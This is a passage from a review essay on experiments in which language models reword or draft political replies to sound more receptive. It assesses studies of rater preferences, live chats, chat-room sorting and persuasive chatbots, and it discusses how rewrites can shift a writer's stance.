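The climate reply changes in a subtler way, which none of the three checks is designed to detect. The rewrite shares most of its subject matter with the original, and "I don't think it's real" doesn't contradict "isn't real". But temperature records can disprove the denier's original sentence and not the rewrite, which only states the denier's opinion. Kambhatla and colleagues cite earlier work on academic writing which holds that hedging strengthens an argument because hedged claims are harder to falsify, but that is a drawback for someone trying to correct the denier.

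The first half of the rewrite also presents the commenter's claim as an opinion, changing "We really need to do something" to "you think we need to do something". An onlooker then sees two people with different opinions instead of a dispute that evidence could settle. The effect would be worse if the roles were reversed. The rewriter could change a scientist's reply to a denier from "climate change is real" to "I think it's real".

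Checking for this kind of change would require measuring how strongly a text commits its writer to a claim. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) partly does this by scoring posts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after a model rewrites them.

### What the raters preferred

Before measuring receptiveness, the researchers asked crowd workers to rate from 0 to 4 whether each reply was a reasonable response to the comment. The original replies averaged 2.32, while GPT-4's averaged between 2.77 for the hedging strategy and 3.33 for acknowledgement. People on Reddit often reply without addressing what the other person said, whereas GPT-4 nearly always referred to the comment. The researchers also suspect that some raters took "reasonable" to mean "receptive", in which case their ratings measured receptiveness, as the main test did, rather than relevance.

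The main test used 75 original replies, each in nine versions: the original, the two baselines and the six strategies. Raters saw the comment with the original reply and one of the rewrites, without knowing which was which, and answered eight questions. The questions adapt the four factors of the dispositional scale to the wording of replies. Answers ran from -3 (the original was definitely more receptive) to +3 (the rewrite was definitely more receptive).

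| Factor | One of the two questions, in short | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Which reply is more likely to make you angry? | 1.84 |
| Curiosity | Which makes you curious about the writer's different opinion? | 1.69 |
| Perceived bias | Which seems biased by what is best for the writer's group? | 1.07 |
| Closed to discussion | Which makes the issue seem not up for debate? | 1.80 |

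The average gain was 1.60, between the answers "slightly" and "probably" in favour of the rewrite. Three to six people judged each pair, and their agreement was 0.54 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the earlier finding that people agree only loosely about what sounds receptive.

Roughly a third of the improvement came simply from having GPT-4 reword the reply. In a regression that allows for differences between comments, the plain paraphrases scored about 0.57 points above the originals, and the strategy rewrites scored a further 1.14 to 1.33 points above the paraphrases. GPT-4 tends to correct grammar and make language more formal, and readers apparently find a tidy reply more open-minded than a messy one. The strategies also did significantly better than the plain request for receptiveness, though they had the advantage of worked examples.

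The smallest gain was on perceived bias. Adding "I understand" can make a reply less irritating without giving the reader any reason to think the writer is impartial. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest telling the model to signal humility or impartiality, but they recognise that the rewrite might then lose some of the original meaning. Partisan replies are often biased, and a rewrite that hid this would mislead the reader.

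The strategies scored similarly, from 1.54 for hedging and gratitude to 1.71 for agreement, and the sample was too small to rank them. The score for gratitude is a little surprising, because thanks are not among the ten features in the updated receptiveness algorithm. But the gratitude samples also soften the writer's claim with phrases such as "I don't think", so the rating doesn't show that thanking someone works by itself.

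Rewriting improved replies with toxicity scores from 0.7 to 0.9 by 0.39 points more than those scoring below 0.5. The researchers found no such significant difference for the baselines and conclude that their strategies are especially useful for toxic replies. But the paraphrases showed a gap of 0.27 points in the same direction, based on only a sixth as much data as the six strategies combined. A simpler explanation is that toxic replies have more room for improvement, however the model rewrites them.

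Ratings like these can also reward a loss of meaning. A reply that gives up its position will naturally seem more open to the other side, and none of the eight questions asked whether the rewrite still said what the writer had meant. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, studied this trade-off directly. They trained a small model to rewrite arguments that were, for example, hostile or excessively emotional. During training, the model earned a reward for each rewrite:

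reward = *α* × similarity to the original + (1 − *α*) × appropriateness

One program scored how similar each rewrite was to the original argument, and another scored how appropriate it was. The researchers set the balance between the two scores with *α*, a number between 0 and 1. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The researchers trained versions with different values of *α* and asked people to judge the rewrites. People preferred the more appropriate rewrites even when these were less similar to the original arguments. Developers who choose a rewriter by asking third parties which text they prefer will therefore tend to choose one that departs from what the writer said.

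Kambhatla and colleagues selected raters for accuracy, experience and living in the United States, not for their opinions. Yet the raters were asked how interested they were in why the writer "has a different view than you", which makes little sense if they agreed with the writer. They also hadn't written the comments being replied to, so they weren't the ones insulted. They compared two versions side by side, which makes differences in tone easy to notice, whereas someone reading a thread sees only one. The original writers never saw the rewrites, so they couldn't say whether they would have sent them. Since no rewrite appeared in a real discussion, the study didn't measure later behaviour, such as whether the commenter would have written back more kindly. The ratings are good evidence that GPT-4 could make a short reply sound more receptive to a bystander, but we need other kinds of experiment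 to show more than that.

### Newer rewriters and newer tests

Later work has improved the instructions and produced better ways to score receptiveness. Isley and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, to rewrite their Reddit verdicts on people's behaviour, and their instructions address several of the faults in GPT-4's rewrites. The model must restate one view that the addressee expressed, and it must not invent one. It may say "I agree" only about a point that the addressee made. It must also keep the original reasons, state the verdict just as clearly, and vary its openings.

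The instructions still encourage hedging. The researchers offer the model "I think Pride is often wonderful and important for young gay people" as an acceptable rewrite of a comment that called Pride wonderful and so important to young gay people. As in the climate reply, an assertion has become an opinion, and "often" weakens it further. The researchers' check on whether the verdict survived would not count this as a fault, because the model doing the check is told not to penalise hedges. GPT-5.6 Terra may well be more faithful than GPT-4 was, but the two studies checked different things on different kinds of text, so their figures don't measure the improvement.

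Isley and colleagues showed 200 Americans pairs of replies, and the participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The gain was 1.66 among participants who agreed that the addressee had behaved badly, so sympathy for the addressee doesn't explain it. The researchers included only rewrites that raised measured receptiveness by a set minimum, and checked by hand that each kept its verdict. The ratings therefore show how people respond to successful rewrites rather than to all of the model's output.

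Rewriting added only 0.13 points to replies written by a language model, which were already much more receptive than those written by people. As with the toxic Reddit replies, rewriting helped most when the original sounded worst.

Isley and colleagues scored receptiveness with a language model that grades each text on ten features, instead of using word counts. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for the existing word-counting software on the same texts. Hostility lowered the score most. Among the positive features, inviting the other person to say more had the largest weight, ahead of acknowledgement and agreement. This supports the elaboration strategy, which HEAR doesn't include. It also suggests a gentler way to rewrite the climate reply, by adding a question such as "What makes you think the disasters are connected?" and leaving the denial unchanged.

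Other researchers have continued to train models specifically for rewriting. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a model that learns, again through rewards, to turn toxic comments into harmless ones with the same stance. One reason for this approach was that the example rewrites in public datasets often change the original stance, and a model that imitates them would learn to do the same.

Softer wording doesn't always make political opponents rate a message more favorably. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, recruited 179 Republicans to read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Each headline was either the original or a version in which a model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder words did not change how trustworthy or complete readers found the headlines, or how willing they were to consider the headlines' point of view. In a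 second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives rated the new versions higher on all three measures. Liberals did not react against them.

This result doesn't contradict the Reddit ratings, because headlines aren't replies and these rewrites added no acknowledgement. But when each reader saw only one version of a headline, as they would in ordinary life, changing the vocabulary had no detectable effect. The rewrites that worked changed more of the content, which a receptive rewrite is supposed to preserve.

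Feroz and Kunst also tested whether a developer could skip the human raters. They gave six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, the newest, the participants' demographic profiles and had the models answer the same questions. All six predicted clear benefits from the milder words, which had not helped with human participants. In the second experiment, three of them predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't occur. Evidently, a language model can judge well whether two texts have the same content and still predict readers' responses poorly.

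In a small study from October 2026, *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, ten people used a browser tool that helped them answer hateful posts. Other people rated the assisted replies higher on all five measures of quality. But these raters agreed little with one another, and because the tasks came in a fixed order, practice could account for some of the difference. The writers liked the tool and felt most responsible for a reply when they had supplied its substance, chosen among several suggestions and edited the result. Some found the strongly empathetic suggestions unlike how they normally talk. Writing with the tool also took longer, because people spent time considering and changing the model's suggestions.

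## Experiments in which people converse with rewriting help

The people who rated GPT-4's rewrites were bystanders comparing two texts. Testing how a rewrite affects the person it is addressed to requires a live disagreement. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, Argyle and colleagues set up hundreds of such disagreements, using OpenAI's GPT-3 for the rewriting. Their experiment is still the most direct test of rewriting help in conversation.

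### The gun-regulation chats

A survey company recruited 1,574 Americans, who first said whether gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave either of the other answers, so some pairs disagreed more strongly than others. Each pair discussed gun policy anonymously by text on the researchers' own chat site.

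The researchers randomly assigned each conversation to be assisted or unassisted. In assisted conversations, one partner (the writer) received suggested rewordings, while the other (the addressee) did not. In the unassisted conversations, which served as controls, neither partner did. The tool intercepted the writer's first message of more than four words, and every other turn after that. Each time, it offered three rewordings in random order: a restatement, a validation (for instance, "I can see you care a lot about this issue") and a version that was simply more polite. If the writer had typed "More laws won't stop criminals", for example, the restatement might begin "You think stricter laws would save lives" and then make the same objection.

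The tool followed this schedule regardless of a message's tone, so it also offered to reword messages that were already friendly. This makes the experiment a good test of regular rewriting help in ordinary disagreements, but it doesn't show whether a model can make a conversation civil again after it has turned hostile.

Writers accepted a rewording about two thirds of the time, but the totals behind this rate are a little puzzling. The researchers report 2,742 suggested rewordings and 1,798 accepted ones, yet a writer could send only one of the three offered each time, so at most a third of the individual rewordings could have been accepted. The accepted total is also exactly twice 899, the number of original messages that the researchers say a rewording replaced. They may have counted each offer twice, which would not change the acceptance rate.

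About 40 percent of the accepted rewordings added politeness, 30 percent added restatement and 30 percent added validation. Much of the help was politeness, which is not the same as receptiveness. Because writers chose which version to send, the researchers couldn't tell which kind of rewording produced the effects.

The researchers found that the accepted rewordings contained more hedges, acknowledgement, agreement, positive emotion and uses of "I" than the messages they replaced. To see whether the content had changed too, they grouped messages into topics such as "Stricter gun laws" and "Self-defense and protection", and found the same mix of topics before and after rewording. This is a weak test of whether the meaning was preserved, because rewording can change a message's stance without changing its topic. "We must ban these guns" and "I can see why people want to keep these guns" might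 well fall into the same group. The increase in agreement is somewhat concerning because when Kambhatla and colleagues later asked GPT-4 for agreement, it tended to invent it.

### Effects on the addressee and on the writer

After the chat, both partners answered five questions about the conversation, including whether they "felt heard and understood" by their partner. Four more questions measured democratic reciprocity by asking about people in general who disagree with the participant on gun policy, for example whether the participant respects their opinions. The table compares people in assisted chats with people in control chats, in points out of 100.

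| | Conversation quality | Democratic reciprocity | Views on gun policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressees, after at least one suggestion to their partner | 4 points higher | 2.5 points higher | No extra change |
| Addressees, in full-length chats | Higher | About 6 points higher | No extra change |
| Writers | No clear gain | Higher, close to the addressees' level | No extra change |

Addressees probably gained more because the suggestions were meant to make them feel understood. Writers received no such attention from their partners and didn't find the conversations better, yet they too became more willing to respect opponents. Argyle and colleagues couldn't say why. Reading three considerate versions of their own message every other turn may have influenced the writers, or the addressees may have treated them better in return.

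The effects are small, perhaps partly because the conversations were already going well. Average scores for conversation quality were all above 75 out of 100, even in the chats without help. Paid strangers talking one to one, with no audience, apparently treat each other quite decently. A quarrel on a public thread leaves more room for improvement, but its participants may also be less willing to accept a considerate rewording. The gains were largest in pairs that disagreed most at the start, which is encouraging for harder cases, though the researchers are less confident in this finding than in their main results.

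People's views on gun policy moved a little during the conversations, but no more with the tool than without it. The researchers had hoped for this result. It is fairly consistent with the vaccine experiments, in which receptive wording did not increase persuasion.

The researchers found none of these effects nearly three months later, which fits earlier research suggesting that effects last only if the help continues. Someone who used a rewriting tool every day would get that continuing help, but each person reading their replies might see only one or two.

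### What the larger estimates rest on

The researchers planned for each chat to continue until the writer had seen four sets of suggestions. Many people left early, so the researchers repeated the analysis for chats that lasted long enough for at least one set, at least two, and so on. They grouped the control chats by how many sets the writer would have seen. The journal version, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), gives the sizes of these groups.

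| Sets of suggestions the chat lasted for | People | Share of everyone assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | 1,574 | 100% |
| At least 1 | 1,373 | 87% |
| At least 2 | 1,018 | 65% |
| At least 3 | 840 | 53% |
| 4 (full length) | 698 | 44% |

The gains of 4 and 2.5 points come from the second row, and the gain of about 6 points comes from the last. Only the first row compares everyone whom the researchers randomly assigned. The article shows the estimate for that row on a chart but doesn't state it in the text. If the tool had no effect on addressees whose chats ended before the first suggestion, the average gain over everyone is 87 percent of the gain in the second row, or about 3.5 points for conversation quality and 2.2 points for reciprocity. These rough figures are safer for predicting what would happen if a website offered the tool to everybody.

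All the estimates below the first row assume that the suggestions did not affect who stayed in the chat. If the interruptions annoyed impatient writers and they quit, the full-length assisted chats would contain more patient people than the full-length control chats, and their patience would be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The tool could also look less useful than it was if considerate messages kept irritable addressees talking, since the assisted chats would then contain more irritable people.

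Argyle and colleagues report several tests that support their assumption, and the group sizes also offer some support. About 44 percent of people in each group (writers, addressees and people in control chats) had full-length chats, so the tool did not make people noticeably more or less likely to stay. It could still have changed which people stayed. For example, impatient writers could have left while an equal number of irritable addressees remained.

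Even if the assumption holds, the figure of 6 points doesn't show that four suggestions work better than one, because nobody randomly assigned people to receive more or fewer. Those who stayed to the end chose to, and they may respond more strongly to a considerate partner. To test whether the number of suggestions matters, researchers would have to randomly assign writers to receive either one set of suggestions or four, in chats of the same length.

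The confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow as well. The researchers calculated them as if the two partners in a control chat had answered independently, but two people who have just had the same conversation will often rate it similarly.

### When the model drafts the whole message

The closest later experiment used a newer model and measured whom people chose to talk to. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, brought together 711 Americans in 80 online sessions. Participants in each session discussed a political issue that divided them fairly evenly, in chat rooms of three or four people. They talked for four rounds of three minutes, and after each round anyone could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

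In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a new message to participants every time someone in their room posted. It worked from the stance that the participant had given in a survey beforehand, so it was drafting messages, not rewording what the person had typed. The researchers compared two kinds of suggestion:

- **Individual suggestions** took account only of the participant's own stance. The model had instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive".
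- **Relational suggestions** also took account of the views of the others in the room. The model had to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and use a cooperative tone, while staying consistent with the participant's own view.

One relational suggestion about immigration called children's safety "key" but added that supporting migrants could also enrich the community.

The researchers measured how far people had sorted themselves by opinion as the correlation between the stances of people who shared a room. A value of 1 would mean that people shared rooms only with those of the same stance, and 0 would mean that stance was unrelated to who shared a room. With relational suggestions the correlation fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, while without help it stayed level or rose slightly. Individual suggestions did not change the correlation significantly, but they were followed by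 a wider gap between the average opinions of different rooms than occurred without help.

About a third of participants changed rooms after each round, with or without help, but relational suggestions seem to have made people less inclined to end up among those who agreed with them. Only 6.4 percent of participants changed their stance at any point, so the mixing came from people moving between rooms rather than changing their minds.

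This is in some ways stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because Huq and colleagues observed what people did. But moving to another chat room for three minutes takes almost no effort, and there were only 20 sessions of each kind. They also don't report democratic reciprocity or how well people felt understood, so the experiment extends the gun-regulation study but doesn't replicate it.

Participants used the suggestions unevenly. In the relational sessions, the model wrote 37 percent of all messages, but a quarter of participants never used it. In both kinds of session, those who relied on it most also posted the most, so a few users could set the tone of a discussion. Participants sent 96 percent of the suggestions they used unedited. In the gun-regulation chats, writers had to compose a message before seeing an alternative, whereas in this experiment they could take part in a political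 discussion without writing a sentence.

Relational suggestions made the conversation more positive, and the messages participants wrote unaided became slightly more positive too. Without help, people's messages became less positive as the gap between their opinions and those of the others in the room grew, but with relational suggestions this hardly happened. Huq and colleagues conclude that the friendlier tone sustained the mixed rooms. However, they did not vary tone independently of everything else, and they measured it with software that scores how positive the wording is, which would also give a high score to a message that concedes half the argument.

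In a further 20 sessions, the researchers gave participants the advice without the drafts, as a constant on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and be cooperative. Their messages became a little more positive, but people sorted themselves by opinion about as much as they did without help. This is only limited evidence that people need a machine to be receptive. The reminder sessions took place in May 2026, nine months or more after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive the drafts or the reminder. An on-screen reminder is also much less instruction than the training in the studies of human language, where writers learned specific phrases and competed for a bonus.

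*Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025), an earlier experiment from the same group, supports the distinction between the two kinds of help. In it, 482 people chatted with a partner who either shared or opposed their views, then played a game that measured trust by how much they cooperated. People cooperated less with opponents than with allies, and suggestions that followed the participant's own views and style widened this gap. Suggestions adapted to the partner raised cooperation with opponents to the level of cooperation with allies. A writing assistant that only helps people say what they already want to say may therefore make political division worse, so it has to be instructed to make replies receptive.

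### Writing help with other aims

Most writing tools on social media are not designed to make people more receptive. In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose tools with 680 Americans in groups of five. Each group had either no AI help or one of the tools: a chat assistant, suggested conversation starters, feedback on draft comments, or suggested replies. The groups used a realistic discussion site to talk for ten minutes about each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

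All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. But all four tools led to more dislikes, and participants with the chat assistant or the conversation starters found other people's comments less informative and of lower quality. Participants also rated the replies they received lower with every tool except the suggested replies. They were much more likely to suspect one another of using AI, and many found the assisted text generic.

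Møller and colleagues also found that AI help lowered the quality of the later conversation in a thread, including comments by people who hadn't used it. In the chat rooms that Huq and colleagues studied, by contrast, people's own writing became more positive when they had relational suggestions. The two findings are compatible, because a thread full of assisted comments could easily be more positive in wording but less interesting in content.

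Of these tools, the one that suggests replies is the closest to a receptive rewriter. It offered replies that agreed, disagreed or were neutral, and people chose an agreeing one 49 percent of the time and a disagreeing one 21 percent. In the discussion of basic income, the share of agreeing replies was 51 percent. The researchers see this as a tendency to avoid divisive positions on controversial subjects. They may be right, but we don't know how often the same people would have agreed without the tool. If the tool made them more agreeable, it changed what they said as well as how they said it. A receptive rewriter avoids this problem only if every version it offers keeps the writer's position.

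The feedback tool left the rewriting to the person. In the conversation about pets, people often ignored its advice and posted their original comment. In the political discussion, they most often revised their arguments. Given a choice, people in a political dispute may use a model to strengthen their case, which won't necessarily make an opponent more willing to listen.

A model can also influence a discussion by summarising it before people reply. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two preregistered experiments in simulated social media feeds, where some people saw an AI-written summary with a thread. People who saw a summary wrote higher-quality comments, with no general increase in toxicity or negative emotion. But they engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary.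 Summaries seem to give people a starting point but also narrow what they discuss.

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, conclude that summaries of online discussions steer both opinions and engagement. They tested written summaries and displays of the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed, using simulated threads and 144 participants. Rewording one reply seems less intrusive because it affects only one commenter's words, but that advantage would shrink if a single model reworded most of the replies.

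### Messages between citizens and officials

Rewriting could also help where people need something from each other and can't leave the conversation. Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, surveyed 220 citizens and 214 civil servants in China about such written exchanges. The citizens judged original and AI-modified versions of official replies, and the civil servants did the same for messages from citizens. The messages included service requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies.

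The citizens found the modified replies more trustworthy and empathetic. The civil servants found the modified messages clearer, more respectful and easier to deal with. The exchanges were imagined, with no real complaints for officials to act on, so the results have the same limits as the ratings of Reddit rewrites.

The modified messages did not consistently convey more urgency. Urgency hardly matters in an argument about climate change, but it may be the most important part of a complaint. An official learns from anger that a problem has gone on too long. Zhang and Nie recognise that standardised messages can lose such signals, and that their own idea of good communication reflects what administrators find convenient. The same loss could happen in the water leak dispute, where GPT-4 turned a threat of court action into a hope of avoiding it. To find out whether softer complaints get worse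 results, researchers would need to follow real complaints and record how quickly officials dealt with them.

### Writing for a whole group

The "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and presented by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, uses a language model to turn several people's opinions into one statement for the whole group. According to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*, these statements reflect both majority and minority views. In Huq and colleagues' summary of the experiments, the statements increased agreement and reduced division among the participants, whereas reading one another's opinions did not have the same effect. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), written by some of the system's developers, discusses whether such a system could help large numbers of people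 deliberate on equal terms. A receptive rewrite should preserve its one writer's position, and it succeeds if the addressee feels heard and still knows that the writer disagrees. A group statement belongs to no single person and aims to find something that people with different positions can accept. For the climate exchange, it might propose that the area should prepare for floods, without addressing whether climate change is real. The two people could usefully agree on that statement, but it would fail as a rewrite of the denier's reply because it leaves out the denial.

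## Experiments in which a chatbot argues with people

When a tool rewords a person's message, the argument can change along with the tone, and either change might explain the recipient's reaction. Researchers can come closer to separating the two by replacing the human writer with a chatbot. They instruct it to oppose each participant's view and randomly assign it to do so receptively or bluntly. Because the chatbot disagrees with the participant in both groups, any difference between the groups must come from the instruction about style. The separation isn't perfect, since the model still writes its own arguments and may choose weaker ones when told to be receptive.

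### Receptive and unreceptive chatbots

Hruschka and Appel ran the most direct test in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 US adults gave their positions on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Each person then explained their most extreme position and discussed it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send at least six messages.

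One version of the chatbot used phrases that Yeomans, Minson and colleagues had linked to receptiveness, and another used unreceptive phrases instead. A third was receptive and also practised active listening, mainly by ending its messages with questions. All three argued against the participant. A control group had a pleasant chat with the model about firefighters. The second experiment left out the version that was receptive but asked no questions.

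The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Positive numbers mean polarisation fell more in the group named first. The two affective measures concern a person who disagrees with the participant on the issue.

| Comparison | Issue polarisation | Warmth towards an opponent | Rating of an opponent's character |
|---|---|---|---|
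| Receptive with questions, against unreceptive | No significant difference | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Receptive with questions, against firefighters | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Receptive without questions, against unreceptive (first experiment only) | No significant difference | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Receptive without questions, against firefighters (first experiment only) | No significant difference | None | 0.21, not significant |

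The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on issue polarisation, which Hruschka and Appel measured as the distance between a person's position and the middle of the scale. Compared with the chat about firefighters, the unreceptive chatbot and the receptive one that asked questions both moderated people's positions by 0.28 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

People's positions moved further than this, by an average of about 0.6 points across all the groups, so the people who had talked about firefighters must have become less extreme too. Hruschka and Appel had picked the issue on which each person's first answer was most extreme, and such answers tend to be milder when people are asked again. Comparing with the control group removes this effect, but simply comparing answers before and after the chat would roughly double the apparent benefit.

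Tone did affect affective polarisation, but much of the gap in warmth arose because people felt colder towards opponents after arguing with the unreceptive chatbot than after chatting about firefighters. In the first experiment, the chatbot that was receptive without asking questions produced no more warmth than the firefighter chat, so it was better than the unreceptive one only because it avoided that harm. Avoiding harm is still useful in rewriting, since the original reply is often hostile. But the result suggests that a considerate reply mostly prevents damage, and may not leave people any warmer towards opponents than if they had never argued.

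Adding questions may help further, though the experiments can't establish this. Hruschka and Appel tested versions with and without questions, then dropped the one without because the results had not differed.

Participants also wrote more receptively when the chatbot was receptive. For the version with questions, the difference from the unreceptive group was 0.61 standard deviations. But when the researchers asked people to answer another participant's opinion on a different topic, those who had talked to the receptive chatbot wrote no more receptively than the others. The earlier studies of human language had shown receptiveness passing from one writer to the next within an exchange, and this result suggests that it may not carry over to a new exchange.

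All of these measurements were taken immediately after the chat. Hruschka and Appel also warn that moderation isn't always desirable, for example when one side wants to deny a minority equal rights, and they chose issues on which compromise seemed reasonable. The climate exchange would not have met that criterion, because a person halfway between accepting and denying climate change is still mistaken.

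### Varying a single reply

People arguing online often exchange only one message each. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, studied this kind of exchange with about 3,300 party supporters in the United States and Britain. Each participant imagined posting on social media about the political issue that mattered most to them. GPT-4 wrote a counterargument, and the participant answered it in their own words.

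The researchers randomly varied four features of the counterargument: whether it relied on evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it signalled willingness to compromise, and which party, if any, its supposed writer supported. They classed an answer as high-quality if it was respectful, contained no partisan attack, and either gave a clear reason for its position or showed willingness to compromise.

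| Feature of the counterargument | Rise in the chance of a high-quality answer |
|---|---|
| Respectful instead of disrespectful | 9 percentage points |
| Evidence instead of emotion | 6 points |
| Willingness to compromise | 5 points |
| No mention of a party | 4 to 5 points |

Together, these features raise the estimated chance of a high-quality answer from 24 to 47 percent, according to a statistical model that adds up their separate effects. The University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025) therefore reports that the likelihood "doubles". The observed rate was 29 percent among the roughly 150 people who saw none of the four favourable features and 47 percent among the roughly 150 who saw all four, or about 1.6 times as high. This comparison is less precise because the groups are smaller, but it is a useful check on the model's estimate.

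A receptive rewriter could not achieve all of this improvement. It can make a reply's tone more respectful, but adding evidence would change the content, and signalling a willingness to compromise would be dishonest if the writer had none. A rewriter that kept strictly to the writer's position would rely mainly on the 9-point gain from respect. That gain was measured against openly disrespectful replies, so it would probably be smaller for a reply that is merely curt, like the climate denier's.

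People who read a disrespectful counterargument also rated its reasoning as weaker and its writer as less well informed, whether it relied on evidence or emotion. None of the four features changed people's positions on the issue or how certain they were. Respect and evidence made people say they were more open to other viewpoints, but no feature made them more likely to click a link to read more about the issue.

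Tone had no detectable effect on affective polarisation either. This seems to contradict Hruschka and Appel, but they asked about feelings towards a person who disagreed on the issue under discussion, whereas Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues asked about feelings towards the two main parties. Similarly, in the experiments on how receptiveness spreads between people, one considerate message improved its writer's reputation much more than that of the writer's side.

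Evidence and willingness to compromise helped about as much in disrespectful counterarguments as in respectful ones. A writer who will not soften their tone can therefore still improve the conversation by giving evidence.

### A chatbot that argues for the middle

The chatbots in both of those studies argued against the participant's view. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), GPT-4o instead argued for the midpoint of a seven-point scale. It had a set of fact-checked arguments to use with participants on each side. In the first experiment, 811 Americans talked to a chatbot for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine, where the midpoint was keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who already held that view.

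The persuasive chatbot reduced people's distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than the control chatbot did, although most people in both groups didn't move. About a month later, Walter surveyed 70 percent of the participants again, under a different researcher's name so that they wouldn't connect the two studies. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were still significantly more moderate.

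Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinions. If it succeeded, part of the difference between the groups comes from people in the control group becoming more settled in their views. People also enjoyed talking to the control chatbot more than the other one and trusted it more, so acknowledgement can make a conversation pleasant without making anyone reconsider.

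Affective polarisation hardly changed in this experiment. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot said they could better understand someone with a very different opinion, but they didn't like such people better or think their moral values closer to their own. The lasting effect was on issue polarisation. In Hruschka and Appel's study, the effects of a receptive tone were on affective polarisation, and nobody checked whether they lasted.

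Walter's second experiment switched to immigration and compared three ways of delivering the same arguments. Some people chatted with the AI, some chatted with a human who would earn a dollar for moving them towards the middle, and others read the list of arguments. Each group had about 280 people, not counting the human persuaders. Average positions moved towards the midpoint in all three groups, though the change in the human chats was too small to distinguish from chance. The groups did not differ significantly from one another.

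This experiment had no control group without persuasion. Because Walter had again excluded people who started in the middle, some of the movement could have come from people answering the same question twice. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the three formats had similar effects than that any of them worked. There was no later survey on immigration.

On a 100-point scale, the AI chat raised participants' agreement that opponents share their moral values by about 3 points, while reading the text or talking to a human persuader reduced people's understanding of opponents. But when Walter gave participants a dollar to share with someone from the other side, all three groups shared about the same amount, between 20 and 25 cents.

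### Who the chatbot claims to be and which side people argue

A reader's response also depends on what they expect from the other person. Kim and colleagues found the largest reductions in polarisation when their chatbot posed as a member of the opposing party but agreed with the participant. Online arguments are usually much closer to the condition in which the chatbot posed as a member of the opposing party and disagreed. Participants in that condition also showed less affective polarisation than those whose chatbot posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them, because they felt warmer towards the opposing party.

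That effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that the effect came partly from their instruction to keep the conversation civil. Some people probably mistook a civil opponent for someone who agreed with them. A receptive rewrite could easily cause the same mistake by opening with "I understand" and leaving the disagreement until the end. Misreading the reply might then make the recipient feel friendlier towards the writer.

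Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, varied the chatbot's manner and the side the human argued. In their main experiment, 469 Americans argued with GPT-5.1, either defending their own view or playing devil's advocate against it. The adversarial chatbot tried to win and used openings such as "No offense, but...", while the collaborative one looked for common ground and used openings such as "Help me see what I'm missing...".

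When people defended their own view, as they normally do online, the chatbot's manner made no significant difference. Affective polarisation, the gap between people's opinions of their own side and the other side, fell by 0.27 standard deviations after collaborative discussions and 0.34 after adversarial debates. The collaborative manner helped only people who were arguing against their own view. Their affective polarisation fell more than that of people who did the same task with an adversarial chatbot, and they showed more empathy and more support for democratic norms.

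Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive chatbot left people colder towards opponents, so it is a little surprising that this adversarial one did not. The setting may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues introduced the task as a role-playing game, with the participant as sparring partner to an outspoken acquaintance at a party, and people take less offence at sharp words in a game. Both versions of the chatbot also finished by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, so even the adversarial conversations ended fairly considerately.

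Defending one's own view against the chatbot reduced both affective and issue polarisation more than playing devil's advocate did. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because classroom research suggested that arguing against one's own position makes people more open-minded. They think the difference came mostly from the chatbot's arguments. People defending their own view had to read a fluent case for the other side, whereas those playing devil's advocate read one for what they already believed.

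The two forms of polarisation were only loosely connected. Changes in people's positions could account for 15 percent of the advantage that defending one's own view had in reducing affective polarisation. The improvement in feelings also didn't carry over to a new issue. When participants returned two weeks later to discuss one, those who had defended their own view were as hostile to people who disagreed with them on that issue as they had been to opponents on the first issue before the first session. This doesn't rule out a lasting effect on the original disagreement.

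### Whether tone or content changes minds

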